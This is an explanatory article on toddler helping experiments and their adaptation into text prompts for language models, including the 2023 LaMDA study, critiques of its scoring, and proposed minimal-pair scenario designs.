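# Toddler helping experiments rewritten as text scenarios for language models

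## The toddler helping experiments and what their controls rule out

Toddler helping experiments are laboratory studies of whether a very young child will help an adult who has a small practical problem. In the best-known experiment, an adult who is drawing accidentally drops a marker and tries to reach it but can't. Children of 18 months often pick it up and hand it back. They seldom do so if the adult throws the marker on the floor on purpose and shows no wish to have it back. *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees* (Warneken and Tomasello, 2006) reports this comparison and nine others with the same design.

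In *Comparing Machines and Children* (2023), researchers gave a written version of the marker scene to LaMDA, a language model from Google, and it often offered to help. What this result means depends on how much of the original experiment the text version preserves. The children saw a stranger's arm and face, and they had to get up and walk over to him. A model receives a few sentences, in which the writer has already decided how to distinguish an accident from a deliberate throw, and it replies with a few sentences.

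A large language model is a computer program that generates text piece by piece, each time predicting a likely continuation of the text so far. It learns to do this by training on an enormous quantity of writing. The text that a user or researcher gives it is called the prompt. A base model, which has had only the initial training on text, continues the prompt, so it may respond to a story about a dropped marker with another paragraph of the story. Developers usually then give the model assistant training, which uses examples of good answers and ratings of the model's own answers, until it responds to questions and instructions as an assistant would. This changes behaviour enough that *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2023), which compares 11 models with children aged 7 to 10, reports results for base models and "instruct" models separately. Some newer systems also generate intermediate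 steps before they give a final answer, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes.

Unlike a toddler, a model that has gone through assistant training has been trained to be helpful, so its offer to fetch the marker may reflect little more than that training. The model may also have seen the scene before. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that the training data for OpenAI's GPT-4 probably included the published stories that psychologists use to test whether people grasp what others believe. The marker task has been in print since 2006, so it could have been in a model's training data too.

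### Ten problems, each in two versions

Warneken and Tomasello wanted to study instrumental helping, which means acting so that another person can reach a practical goal they are failing to reach. It doesn't include comforting someone who is crying. Earlier researchers had already watched toddlers join in with housework. *The proximate regulation of prosocial behaviour* describes American experiments in which children between one and a half and two and a half years old helped with chores, such as holding the shovel while an adult swept up bits of paper. But the researchers had no baseline version of the chore in which the adult needed nothing, so they couldn't tell whether a child who held the shovel cared about the adult getting the floor clean or just liked sweeping.

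The 2006 study included that version of every task. Twenty-four children aged 18 months each encountered a man they did not know in ten situations, which Warneken and Tomasello sorted into four categories. In the out-of-reach tasks, the man wants something he cannot reach. In the physical-obstacle tasks, something blocks him, as when he faces closed cabinet doors with his hands full. In the wrong-result tasks, he makes a mistake the child can put right, such as letting a book slip off a stack. In the wrong-means tasks, he uses the wrong method, such as groping through a small hole for a spoon when the box has a flap at the side.

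Each situation had a need condition, in which the adult had an unmet goal, and a no-need condition, in which much the same happened but he needed nothing. The original paper calls these conditions "experimental" and "control". For each task, the researchers also chose a target behaviour in advance, the one act that would count as help, such as handing over the marker or opening the cabinet.

In the need condition the adult followed a script of three phases, each about ten seconds long:

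1. He looked only at the object.
2. He looked back and forth between the object and the child.
3. He went on doing so and also named his problem ("My marker!").

The experimenter never asked for help, and he neither thanked nor rewarded a child who helped. In the no-need condition, he looked at the object for 20 seconds with a neutral face.

Every child did all ten tasks, five in the need condition and five in the no-need condition, in an order that the researchers varied systematically. For each task, 12 children saw the adult in difficulty and 12 others saw him content, so no child saw the marker both dropped and thrown. Comparing different children makes the results somewhat less precise, because toddlers differ a good deal in how forward they are with strangers, but it also kept children from learning from one version of a task what the adult wanted in the other.

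### What the 18-month-olds did

In six of the ten tasks, including at least one from every category, the children performed the target behaviour significantly more often when the adult needed help. For tasks with several trials, the researchers calculated the percentage of trials in which each child performed the behaviour and compared the two groups' averages with a t test (22 degrees of freedom). For the other tasks, they used Fisher's exact test to compare the number of children in each group who did and did not perform it.

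| Task | Category | Test | p value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper ball | Out of reach | t = 4.30 | below 0.001 |
| Clothespin | Out of reach | t = 4.38 | below 0.001 |
| Marker | Out of reach | t = 2.70 | below 0.05 |
| Cap | Out of reach | Fisher | 1.0 |
| Cabinet | Physical obstacle | t = 3.08 | below 0.01 |
| Chair | Physical obstacle | Fisher | 0.48 |
| Books | Wrong result | t = 2.33 | below 0.05 |
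| Clips | Wrong result | t = 1.04 | 0.31 |
| Flap | Wrong means | Fisher | below 0.05 |
| Tool | Wrong means | Fisher | 0.22 |

If need made no difference in any task, ten tests at the conventional threshold of 0.05 would produce 0.5 false positives on average, so chance is a poor explanation for six significant results. The evidence is stronger for some of the six than for others. The Bonferroni correction, a strict safeguard against false positives, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it here to 0.005. Only the paper ball and clothespin tasks clearly meet that threshold. The marker task, which is the one most people retell, does not, but its t value still corresponds to a difference of about 1.1 standard deviations between the two groups, a large effect by the standards of psychology. With 12 children in each group, a difference of less than about 0.85 standard deviations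 could not have reached significance even at the 0.05 threshold.

For the same reason, the four tasks without a significant difference do not show that need was irrelevant in them. They also failed in different ways. In *Means-Inference as a Source of Variability in Early Helping*, Bridgers and Gweon (2018) re-examined the ten tasks to ask why toddlers helped in some and not in others. In the Clips task, the adult has clips lined up on a board, and he either tries and fails to add three more or deliberately lays the three beside the board. Children tended to put the clips on the board in both cases. Bridgers and Gweon suspect that the row of clips already in place made a goal obvious whatever the adult did. If they are right, children could infer from the scene what somebody ought to want, so the no-need condition was not really free of need. A careless detail in a no-need scene written for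 a language model can imply a need in the same way.

In the other three tasks children hardly acted in either condition, even though the adult's goal seems plain. He wants to sit on a chair with a bottle on it, get blocks out of a tall box with a transparent side, or reach his cap. Bridgers and Gweon distinguish working out what the other person wants (goal-inference) from working out what to do about it (means-inference). Before the flap and cabinet tests, children had a chance to open the flap and the doors themselves. But they had never moved an object off the chair, and they had watched the adult use the rake (the "tool") without trying it. The cap belonged to the man, and children may have been unsure whether they were allowed to touch it. Bridgers and Gweon acknowledge that all this is speculation after the fact, but it is a good reason not to assume that a child who doesn't act doesn't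 want to help.

Of the 24 children, 22 helped in at least one task. The average delay before helping was 5.2 seconds, and 84% of the acts of help came in the first ten-second phase, before the adult had looked at the child or mentioned the problem.

Warneken and Tomasello also gave the same basic tasks, slightly modified, to three young human-raised chimpanzees. All three handed over out-of-reach objects more often when their caretaker was reaching for them than when the caretaker was not (5 times against 0, 10 against 3, and 9 against 0, out of a possible 13 in each condition). The chimpanzees did not help reliably in tasks involving obstacles, wrong results or wrong means.

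### Younger children help with less

A year later, in *Helping and Cooperation at 14 Months of Age*, Warneken and Tomasello (2007) gave the six successful tasks to 24 children four months younger. Each child met three tasks in the need condition and three in the no-need condition, so every comparison was again between two groups of 12. Most tasks had three trials. A research assistant who did not know the hypotheses scored the videotapes, and Warneken independently scored a fifth of the sessions. The two agreed perfectly on whether a child had performed the target behaviour, as expected for behaviour as visible as handing over a marker.

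The 14-month-olds helped reliably only in the three reaching tasks: paper ball (t = 4.47), marker (t = 2.49) and clothespin (t = 1.79). The tests were one-tailed, meaning they looked only for a difference in the predicted direction. The 2006 results make that choice defensible, but the clothespin difference would not have been significant on a two-tailed test. The researchers found no significant difference in the tasks with the flap, the books and the cabinet.

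The children helped in 28% of need trials, and in 39% of those that involved reaching. Eighteen of the 24 children helped at least once. They took 6.9 seconds on average to help, and 71% of the helping acts came in the first phase, while the adult was still looking only at the object.

The toddlers didn't help in most need trials, but the study still counts as evidence of early helping because they helped more often in those trials than in the control versions of the same scenes, where the adult didn't need help. A language model that offers help in every need trial would help more often than the toddlers did, but that alone wouldn't show that it helps more when help is needed.

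Warneken and Tomasello suggest that the younger children managed only the reaching tasks because an outstretched arm makes a goal unusually easy to see and leaves little doubt about what to do. Both are less obvious when an adult is putting parcels away. In the flap task, some children seem to have had trouble working out how to get the spoon, since they copied the adult's error and fumbled for it through the hole.

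Researchers have also found the basic pattern outside Leipzig. According to *The proximate regulation of prosocial behaviour*, infants in studies in Brazil, Canada, Germany, India and Peru helped an adult with a practical problem and did little or nothing when there was no problem, although overall rates of helping varied between cultures.

### What the thrown marker rules out

If the researchers had only ever dropped the marker by accident, a child who brought it back might have had reasons unrelated to the man's drawing. She might have liked fetching things that had just hit the floor, as many toddlers do. She might have preferred things to be where they were a moment ago. Or she might have enjoyed the drop and returned the marker so that he could do it again.

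But these explanations all predict the same behaviour when the experimenter throws the marker down deliberately. The marker has still just hit the floor, it is still no longer in his hand, and a throw is at least as entertaining as a drop. If children fetched for any of these reasons, they should fetch about equally often in both conditions, but they do not. In their 2009 review, *Varieties of altruism in children and chimpanzees*, Warneken and Tomasello describe the deliberate throw as a control for the general tendency to fetch fallen objects.

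*Altruistic food sharing behavior by human infants after a hunger manipulation* later used the same design with fruit. An adult either accidentally dropped a piece of fruit onto a tray and reached for it without success, or threw it there and only looked at it. Because the fruit went from his hand to the tray in both cases, a child who simply wanted to return food to whoever last held it would have the same reason to act each time.

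Warneken argued in the Max Planck Society's press release *Baby’s helping hands* (2006) that the children had not fetched the clothes peg automatically, since they left it alone when he threw it. (The peg and marker scenes are nearly the same, and the caption under the clothespin clip on the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology's *Study videos* page describes a marker.) His wording is slightly stronger than the statistics support, because a significant t test shows only that one group fetched more often than the other, and some children in both groups may have fetched.

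The two conditions in the 2006 study also differed in ways unrelated to the adult's intention. The need condition lasted 30 seconds and the no-need condition 20, and the adult looked at the child and spoke only in the need condition. These differences are less serious than they sound, because 84% of the help came before he looked at the child or spoke. In the 2007 study, the adult looked back and forth between the child and the object in both conditions, which removed most of the imbalance. He still reached for the object and failed only in the need condition, because an adult who has thrown his marker away has no reason to reach for it. This cue becomes a bigger problem when both scenes are written as text.

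The children may have taken the adult's outstretched arm as a request and complied with it. The no-need condition cannot exclude this, because the adult doesn't reach for the marker after throwing it. Warneken and Tomasello offered three pieces of evidence against this explanation. First, people who request something usually make eye contact and speak, and most of the help came before the adult had done so. Second, the children held on to the object while he reached for it in only 25% of helping acts, which suggests that they had decided to hand it over before they went to get it. Third, his gesture was a grasp, unlike the open upturned palm that people use to ask for something, and in the paper ball task he was reaching with tongs. The argument is reasonable for infants, though it depends on how they behaved and on what requests normally look like. It would not transfer to a model, because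 assistant training largely trains models to respond to requests.

The same kind of control can be used in text, though it tests for a different tendency. The thrown marker tests whether toddlers pick things up just because they like to. A language model has no such liking, but it may tend to offer help even when nobody needs it. A scene in which the adult needs nothing can reveal this, provided that the text gives no hint that the adult wants something.

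This proviso can fail even with live children. In *Spontaneous Altruism by Chimpanzees and Young Children* (2007), Warneken, Hare and colleagues had one adult snatch a pen from another and put it out of her reach. Eighteen-month-olds returned it more often if she reached for it than if she only looked at it. When the researchers retested the children who had helped, this time with obstacles in the way, her reaching no longer made a difference. Warneken and colleagues think it likely that the children had learned in the first round that she wanted the pen. A model that reads the dropped-marker and thrown-marker scenarios in one conversation could learn something similar.

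Warneken and Tomasello claimed in 2006 that the children's behaviour required both an understanding of other people's goals and an altruistic motivation to help. The comparison between need and no-need scenes supports the claim about goals fairly directly, since a child who cannot tell an unmet goal from a satisfied one has no basis for treating the two scenes differently. It gives much weaker support to the claim about altruism. A child might respond to unmet goals because she likes to see actions completed, or because she enjoys the attention she gets by handing things to adults. In either case, she would return the dropped marker and ignore the thrown one.

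Warneken (2013), in *The Development of Altruistic Behavior*, therefore treats understanding an unfulfilled goal and being motivated to act on it as separate requirements, and relies on further experiments to show the motivation. Toddlers went on helping when their parents were out of the room, and they left an attractive toy to help. Offering a reward did not make them help more, and after receiving rewards for a while they helped less. Psychologists still dispute what motivates the child, but these experiments bear on the dispute because they vary what the helper stands to gain or lose, whereas the thrown-marker control varies only what the adult wants.

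## The first text version, given to LaMDA in 2023

Eliza Kosoy, Emily Rose Reagan, Leslie Lai, Alison Gopnik and Danielle Krettek Cobb, of the University of California, Berkeley, and Google, rewrote twelve classic experiments on infants and young children, including the helping task, as conversations in *Comparing Machines and Children*. LaMDA took the child's part. One of the other experiments tests whether children understand that a car still exists after it drives behind a curtain, and another tests whether they can predict where a girl thinks her toy is when somebody has moved it without her knowledge.

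The team wanted to find out which parts of children's knowledge can be learned from language alone. A language model has never handled an object, so its successes might show what people can learn from what others say, and its failures might show what they have to learn by exploring. The researchers also considered a rival hypothesis, that LaMDA's abilities would roughly match those of children at a particular age. They rejected it because LaMDA did worse on some tasks that babies pass than on others that children master years later.

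The helping task supports the team's more optimistic conclusion that the core of social understanding may be available through language. They presented *Comparing Machines and Children* in December 2023 at a workshop on AI and moral psychology at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. In the abstract, they called this area "social and proto-moral understanding".

### Why they chose LaMDA

The researchers used a version of LaMDA with 137 billion parameters, the numbers set in training. It was one of two versions that Google allowed researchers to publish on, though it was already not the newest. It had not been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the form of assistant training that relies on people's ratings of a model's answers. The team regarded this as an advantage because, if raters mark down the mistakes that would reveal a failure on a developmental task, the training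 may remove those mistakes, and outsiders could not tell what the model would have done without it.

That makes LaMDA a better subject for a helping experiment than most chatbots, since nobody had used this method to turn it into an eager assistant. But people had shaped its replies in other ways. According to *LaMDA*, by Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), Google first trained the model on 1.56 trillion words, including more than a billion dialogues, and then collected 6,400 further conversations between the model and paid crowdworkers. Other crowdworkers judged whether each reply was sensible, specific and interesting. Google used their labels to train a component that ranks candidate replies and picks the best, and a separate set of labels to filter out unsafe ones. Kosoy's team acknowledged that LaMDA had "some fine-tuning", meaning further training of this kind.

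Ranking replies partly by specificity may have encouraged LaMDA to offer help in both versions of the scene. Thoppilan and colleagues counted a reply as specific if it fitted its context and would not fit many others, so "Me too" scored no points and "Me too. I love Eurovision songs" scored one. An offer to pick up something that has just landed on the floor is highly specific by this standard, whether or not its owner wants it back. Nobody has tested whether the ranking had this effect, but the possibility means that the absence of reinforcement learning doesn't show that LaMDA's offers came from pretraining alone.

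### From the laboratory to a prompt

When children had answered questions aloud, the researchers copied the questions exactly from the published study. When the original study measured how long infants looked at something, they asked LaMDA which thing it preferred. They described puppet shows and other visual scenes in words. None of these rules fits the helping task, where the child responds by acting, so the researchers looked at whether LaMDA offered to help.

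The paper links to a separate online document containing the prompts and LaMDA's output. The paper itself only summarizes the helping task. LaMDA received evidence that an actor had caused an outcome either intentionally or unintentionally, and the researchers checked whether it offered help in both cases or only in the unintentional one. This is roughly the comparison between the dropped and the thrown marker.

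In pilot work, LaMDA sometimes cited the published studies in its answers, so the team changed names, objects and colours throughout. The Sally-Anne task, a well-known test of whether children understand false beliefs, became the Rose-Eliza task. The team also replaced "blicket", a word psychologists had invented so that no child would have heard it before, with "Zerpda". LaMDA then confidently identified the Zerpda as a bright blue wig. These changes make it harder for a model to recognise a study by its vocabulary, but they don't change the plots, such as someone dropping an object and being unable to reach it.

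Because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, the researchers ran every prompt ten times and averaged the scores. Repeating a prompt shows how consistently LaMDA responded to one wording, but not whether it would have made the same offers if the accident had been described differently. In that respect, ten runs are a much weaker sample than ten children. According to Thoppilan and colleagues, even LaMDA without its later training generates 16 candidate replies and returns the highest-scoring one. If the 2023 runs used a similar procedure, the ten replies may have been more alike than they would otherwise have been, because an occasional odd offer or silence would seldom have been selected.

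### The response score

The team invented the Large Language Model Response Score, which ran from 0 to 10 in the first version of the paper. A zero meant LaMDA had responded neither appropriately nor as a child would, and a score in the middle meant a partly correct answer with some similarity to a child's. To score 10, LaMDA had to answer every question correctly and respond as children do throughout, including on any control prompts. If it failed a control question, it immediately scored zero. The second version kept this rule but shortened the scale to 0 to 5, gave each prompt equal weight and had blind coders do the scoring.

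Blind coding means keeping raters unaware of something that could sway them, and it is a real improvement. But it is limited here, because raters can't judge whether an offer of help was appropriate without knowing whether the person in the scene needed help.

The score also doesn't distinguish an appropriate response from a childlike one. This works for questions with a right answer that children reliably give, but it works badly for helping. Warneken and Tomasello's 14-month-olds didn't help in most need trials, so a model that usually didn't help the man would have resembled them quite closely, but the scale has no obvious place for such a model.

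### What LaMDA scored on the helping task

The second version of the paper gives LaMDA 4.28 out of 5 for an out-of-reach task and 3.62 for a physical-obstacle task. In the first version the scores were 8.8 and 6.6 out of 10. The later figures are not simply half the earlier ones, which would be 4.4 and 3.3, so the change of scoring made some difference, mostly to the obstacle task. The first version's scores for a selection of tasks put the two in context:

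| Task | Domain in the paper | Score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Preferring a character who helps to one who hinders | Social understanding | 10.0 |
| Helping, object out of reach | Social understanding | 8.8 |
| Helping, physical obstacle | Social understanding | 6.6 |
| Knowing that a hidden object still exists | Objects and actions | 8.0 |
| Recognising an irrational way to reach a goal | Objects and actions | 7.3 |
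| Predicting which object someone will reach for | Objects and actions | 3.0 |
| False belief about what is in a candy box | Theory of mind | 7.3 |
| Sally-Anne false-belief task | Theory of mind | 4.7 |
| Working out a simple gear mechanism | Causal reasoning | 6.4 |

The researchers add that LaMDA often offered to help. But it sometimes did so even when the actor had dropped something on purpose, and it had trouble recognising when somebody didn't need help. The paper gives no count of either kind of offer.

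### Why the score can't be taken apart

The hit rate and the false-offer rate would describe LaMDA's behaviour on this task much better than any overall score. The hit rate is how often the model offers help when someone needs it, and the false-offer rate is how often it offers help when nobody does. A model shows differential helping if its hit rate is higher than its false-offer rate on matched scenes.

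The two published scores, 8.8 and 6.6, probably each combine prompts in which the person needed help with prompts in which he didn't. The table of results labels them "Out of Reach" and "Physical Obstacle", which are two of Warneken and Tomasello's four categories, each with its own need and no-need conditions. The results text, however, describes an actor who drops something either by accident or on purpose, then reports the scores for "the two conditions". This could mean that LaMDA scored 8.8 on accidents and 6.6 on deliberate drops, where it lost about a third of the marks by offering help that wasn't needed. The table labels are more plausible, because a deliberate drop is the natural counterpart to an object out of reach but makes little sense as the counterpart to a closed cabinet.

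Some arithmetic shows how much this conceals. The following is a constructed example, since the real rubric also allowed partial marks. Suppose that half of the score came from the need prompt and half from the no-need prompt, and that LaMDA got full marks for each correct decision and none for each wrong one. With *h* for the hit rate and *f* for the false-offer rate, the score *S* out of 5 would be

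*S* = 5 × (*h* + 1 − *f*) / 2, which gives *h* − *f* = 2*S*/5 − 1.

The difference between the two rates would be 0.71 for the out-of-reach task (*S* = 4.28) and 0.45 for the obstacle task (*S* = 3.62). Both would be good evidence of differential helping, but the rates themselves would still be unknown. A score of 3.62 could equally come from a model that offered help every time somebody needed it and also in 55% of the scenes where nobody did, or from one that never offered help when nobody needed it but missed 55% of the people in need.

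The rule about failed controls complicates this further, because it is unclear what counted as a control. Suppose the deliberate drop was the control, a false offer reduced the whole run to zero, and only runs in which LaMDA got both scenes right earned full marks. A score of 3.62 would then mean that LaMDA got both right in 72% of runs and made a false offer in at most 28%. But the paper's summary of the rule uses the term "control question", which could also mean a question about what had happened in the story, and a false offer might then have lowered LaMDA's score much less. Anyone who wants the actual rates would have to recount the replies in the online document.

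### What "above chance" could mean

The researchers describe both helping scores as above chance and averages of about 5 out of 10 in other domains as "at chance". They seem to treat the middle of the scale as the score a model with no relevant ability would get. In the first version, they report no baseline that would justify this and no statistical test.

Chance performance is easy to define when a test has fixed options. In the reaching task, an actor repeatedly reaches for one of two objects, the objects change places, and LaMDA has to predict which one he will reach for next. If correct answers earn full marks and wrong ones nothing, random guessing averages 5 out of 10. The Sally-Anne task is less simple because LaMDA has to answer both where a character thinks the toy is and, as a control question, where it really is. A model that picked a place at random each time would fail the control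 question in half of its runs and score zero for them. Even if passing the control question alone earned half marks, the model would average only 3.75. The researchers call LaMDA's score of 4.7 chance performance, but it would be better than guessing.

A free reply to a scene about a dropped object has no fixed options, so a truly random reply would probably be about something else and score zero. It is more useful to compare LaMDA with simple habits, such as always or never offering help. Under the equal-weight scheme above, both habits score exactly 2.5 out of 5, as does tossing a coin, so the middle of the scale would be a sensible baseline. If a false offer reduces the run to zero, a model that always offers help scores zero and one that tosses a coin averages 1.25. LaMDA scored above all of these, which is some reason to think that its offers depended on the scene. This is not strong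 evidence, because a model that always offered help could also have scored well if the raters gave generous partial marks for polite but unnecessary offers.

### How far the result supports learning from language

The researchers argue that because LaMDA learned from text, anything it does reliably can be learned from text, given enough of it and some human guidance. This part of their argument is sound, and they state the wider conclusion cautiously, with a "perhaps" and a "may". They also say they are asking whether LaMDA responds as a child would, not what it understands.

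LaMDA often offered help, but it is hard to say what it did reliably. Many texts describe people offering help to someone in difficulty, and a model could learn that habit without learning to check whether the person still wants anything. The deliberate drop tests for that check, and LaMDA failed it whenever it offered help anyway. These false offers may have been rare, in which case the conclusion largely stands, but the paper says only that they happened "sometimes", which could mean one run in ten or four in ten.

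LaMDA's other scores add to the doubt. It got only 3.0 for predicting which object a person would reach for, although the prompt described him repeatedly reaching for the same one. The researchers point out that infants as young as five months can do this. If LaMDA couldn't infer what someone wanted from several reaches, it seems unlikely that it succeeded on the helping task by inferring this from an accident. A prompt that already described the drop as accidental might have made that inference unnecessary.

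The individual scores also separate social understanding from the other domains less sharply than the averages do. The social average of 8.47 comes from three scores, including a perfect 10 for preferring a helpful character to an obstructive one. In that task, LaMDA judges other people's conduct and no one needs its help. The other two scores, both for helping, average 7.7. The lower of these, 6.6 for the obstacle task, is below the 7.3 for the candy-box task, which is in a domain where the researchers say LaMDA performed at chance. It is also almost the same as the 6.4 for the simple gear mechanism, which is in LaMDA's worst domain.

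The LaMDA result does not show that children learn when to help through language. The 14-month-olds who handed things over knew very few words, and the chimpanzees handed things over too. The result fits a narrower claim better, that written language contains enough information for a model to learn roughly when people offer each other help.

### Newer models

Google has since replaced LaMDA with other model families, so these scores don't describe the models in use in 2026. Based on searches of preprints and the wider web, no later study appears to have given the same helping task to a model from 2025 or 2026. Three projects from 2026 are similar to it in different ways.

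*BabyReasoningBench* (Dhole, 2026) turns 19 kinds of reasoning task from developmental psychology into multiple-choice questions. Kosoy's team had used several of these tasks, but none is a helping task. Dhole tested two small models whose training data included speech addressed to children, and they averaged 52% and 54%. He says that most such tasks are trivial for the most capable current models once they are in text form, but he reports no scores for those models. Each task has eleven differently worded questions, which avoids one weakness of the LaMDA study.

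*CogToM* (2026), a set of tests of how well language models reason about people's minds, includes a text version of an experiment that the psychologist Andrew Meltzoff published in 1995. The model reads about somebody who tries and fails to do something, and has to identify what the person meant to do. This covers the first half of the helping problem, working out the unmet goal, but not whether the model would then offer to help.

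*PASK* (2026), a study of AI agents meant to help without waiting for a request, comes closest to measuring the offers themselves. In its simplest test, a model reads a fragment of what a user has said and a short profile of that user, then decides whether the user needs help and, if so, what kind. Unlike the LaMDA study, *PASK* scores cases where the user needs help separately from cases where the user doesn't. When the user needed help, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 38.9 points, GPT-5 Mini 66.5 and Gemini 3 Flash 83.3, although the prompts encouraged the models to be proactive. Many of the models were good at either helping or staying silent, but not both.

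These are requests for ordinary assistance with no dropped markers, and several of the models are smaller, cheaper members of their families. Even so, the low scores come from overlooking people who needed something, whereas Kosoy's team noticed LaMDA offering help to people who didn't need it. A newer model given the marker scenes might make either mistake or neither.

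## Writing an accidental drop and a deliberate throw in words

Testing a newer model on the marker scene requires deciding how to describe the drop in words. In the laboratory, the child sees the man fumble, reach and fail, and has to work out without being told that he dropped the marker by accident. If the prompt is worded "he accidentally drops the marker", the model has less to infer than the child did.

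### What changes when the adult throws the marker

The two live versions differ in how the marker leaves the man's hand, whether he reaches for it, where he looks and whether he speaks. Warneken and Tomasello matched only his looks at the child across the two versions, and only in their 2007 study.

Later researchers have matched more of these cues across conditions. Dunfield, Best and colleagues (2019), in *Motivating Moral Behavior*, had the adult say one word in each condition. In one, she let a toy drop over the edge of a table, said "oops!" and reached for it. In the other, she put the toy on the floor, said "there!" and folded her arms. Each child saw both conditions. Of 14 typically developing children, with an average mental age of just over three, seven returned the toy after "oops!" and none did after "there!".

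Barragan and Meltzoff (2021), in *Human infants can override possessive tendencies to share valued items with others*, tested 19-month-olds with their own favourite toys and bottles. The adult introduced each object with the same words in both conditions, kept a pleasant but neutral face, and held the object for about five seconds before it fell. Across two experiments, 19 of the 48 infants who saw him fumble the objects and reach for them gave him at least one, compared with none of the 48 who saw him toss them and rest his hands.

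| Study | Need condition | No-need condition | Same in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warneken and Tomasello, 2006 | Drops marker, reaches, looks at child, speaks | Throws marker, looks only at it | Marker goes from hand to floor |
| Warneken and Tomasello, 2007 | Drops marker, reaches, looks at child, speaks | Throws marker, looks at it and later at child | Also the looks at the child |
| Dunfield and colleagues | Drops toy, "oops!", reaches | Places toy on floor, "there!", folds arms | One spoken word, ten-second limit |
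| Barragan and Meltzoff | Fumbles object, reaches | Tosses object, rests hands | Introduction, face, holding time |
| Warneken and colleagues, 2007 | Reaches for pen | Only looks at pen | How the pen got there, sounds, looks at child |

In the first four rows, the way the object falls and what the adult does next always change together. A child who helps when the adult fumbles the object and reaches for it, but not when the adult tosses it and keeps their hands still, could be responding to either cue.

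The pen experiment by Warneken and colleagues, in the last row, isolates the effect of reaching. A second adult put the pen on the same stool every time, so nobody dropped or threw anything. The woman who had been writing reached for the pen in one condition and not in the other. In both, she made sounds while watching it for 30 seconds, then called the child's name and looked back and forth for another 30. Eighteen infants saw her reach and 18 did not, with ten trials each. Those who saw her reach helped more often, and 16 of the 18 helped at least once.

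So a reach can increase helping when everything before it is identical. But even without a reach, a child could guess that the woman wanted her pen back, since somebody had just snatched it while she was writing a letter. The experiment also can't show whether children use the fumble itself. To test that, researchers would need one condition in which the adult fumbles an object and ignores it, and another in which he throws it and then reaches for it. Neither appears in these five experiments, perhaps because a man who throws his marker away and then strains to get it back looks odd in a laboratory. In a text scenario, either condition can be written by changing one sentence.

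### Three ways to write the accident

A text can state the intention, hint at it, or describe only what a camera would have recorded. The prompts in the table are invented examples, not taken from any study. Each would begin "You are in a room with Tom, who is drawing at a table" and end with the same question about what the model would do.

| What the text gives | Accident | On purpose |
|---|---|---|
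| A label | He accidentally drops the marker on the floor. | He deliberately drops the marker on the floor. |
| A hint | He drops the marker on the floor. "Oops," he says. | He drops the marker on the floor. "There," he says. |
| Behaviour only | His fingers loosen as he draws, and the marker falls to the floor. | He holds the marker out, opens his fingers, and it falls to the floor. |

The first two rows are minimal pairs, meaning that the two texts differ only in the feature under test, here a single word. Both texts use "drops" because "throws" already implies an intention and "slips" the lack of one. The third row can't be a strict minimal pair because two different movements need different words. It comes closest to what the children had to do, but the writer has still chosen which details to record, and "loosen" hints at an accident.

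None of the six texts states whether Tom wants his marker back. "Accidentally" means only that he didn't intend to drop it. People usually want back what they drop by accident, so a model can get most such scenes right by offering help whenever the word appears, without considering what Tom is trying to do.

In *Inferring Latent Intentions*, Quan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) divide reasoning about other people's intentions into two steps. The reasoner first chooses the intention that best explains what it has observed, then combines that intention with the observations to draw a conclusion. In the marker scenario, the first step goes from a slipping marker and an outstretched arm to "Tom wants it back", and the second goes from there to "handing it over would help". A label supplies a large part of the first step, which leaves the reasoner less to infer.

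Quan and colleagues tested the two steps in a word game. Five of six players receive the same secret word, and the sixth, the spy, receives a different one. The players describe their words and vote on who the spy is. As the spy, agents that went straight from the descriptions to a decision won about 9.6% of their games, judging by the paper's reported improvements. Agents that first worked out who probably held which word won about 13.7%, and those that also had a theorem prover, a program that checks logical steps, won 17.1%. The models were old, such as GPT-4o, and an "intention" in this game is just a hidden role. Still, the result suggests that a model can lose by skipping the first step even when it has the information it needs, and a prompt that contains "accidentally" would hide that weakness.

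Better evidence that hints and statements affect models differently comes from *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026). Wu and Shi gave Google's Gemma 4 12B a story about a doctor who reports a colleague for billing an insurer for services he never provided. They measured how strongly the model attributed various motives to the doctor, both in its ratings and in its internal activations. They measured the activations with a linear probe, a simple statistical tool that learns to recognise a feature in them. On their scale, 1 is the level for short texts that state a motive outright and 0 is the level for texts that state its opposite.

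With an explicit statement that the doctor wanted to harm his colleague, the internal reading for that motive rose to between 0.90 and 1.01. With one added sentence that only gave him a reason for resentment, the reading rose by 0.24 on average, to well below that level, and the model's ratings rose by a similar amount. So the model registered an implied motive, but more weakly than a stated one. If the same holds for accidents, the label row of the table would make a model look better at telling the two scenes apart than the behaviour row would. Checking this requires running all three rows.

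### Crossing the fall with the reach

In the live experiments, the experimenters always reached for the object after an accidental drop and kept their hands still after a deliberate throw. The four constructed texts below break up these pairings. Each has 27 words and would follow the same opening sentence about Tom.

| | Tom reaches | Tom doesn't reach |
|---|---|---|
| The marker slips | The marker slips from Tom's hand and lands on the floor beside you. Tom looks at it and stretches out one arm, but his fingers stop short. | The marker slips from Tom's hand and lands on the floor beside you. Tom looks at it and leans on one arm, and his fingers lie still. |
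| Tom throws it | Tom throws the marker down and it lands on the floor beside you. Tom looks at it and stretches out one arm, but his fingers stop short. | Tom throws the marker down and it lands on the floor beside you. Tom looks at it and leans on one arm, and his fingers lie still. |

The top left and bottom right texts reproduce the original contrast. A model could offer help in the first and not in the second for different reasons, and only its responses to the other two texts can show which reason applies. The next table shows how a model with each of four simple habits would respond. These responses are deduced from the design, not observed in any model.

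| Habit | Slips, reaches | Slips, doesn't reach | Throws, reaches | Throws, doesn't reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the reach | Offer | No offer | Offer | No offer |
| Follow the word for the fall | Offer | Offer | No offer | No offer |
| Require both | Offer | No offer | No offer | No offer |
| Always offer | Offer | Offer | Offer | Offer |

The text in which Tom throws the marker and then reaches for it is the most useful of the four. He may have changed his mind or meant to throw it somewhere else, but he now wants something he can't get. A model that responds to his need should offer to pass it to him, while one that has only learned that people help after accidents would not be expected to. The writer can make the test harder by replacing "slips" and "throws" with "accidentally drops" and "deliberately drops", which makes the misleading word more prominent.

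The text in which the marker slips and Tom stays still is harder to interpret. Many polite adults would pick the marker up without waiting to see whether he reached for it, and he may not have reacted yet. If the model offers to help, that is weak evidence that it misread the scene. Before counting the offer as an error, a researcher should ask some people what they would do.

A cleaner test of the word "accidentally" is an accident that leaves the person with nothing to wish for. In this constructed pair, Tom drops something he was about to discard, and it lands where he wanted it:

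- Tom is about to throw away a dried-up marker. He accidentally drops it, and it lands in the bin beside you.
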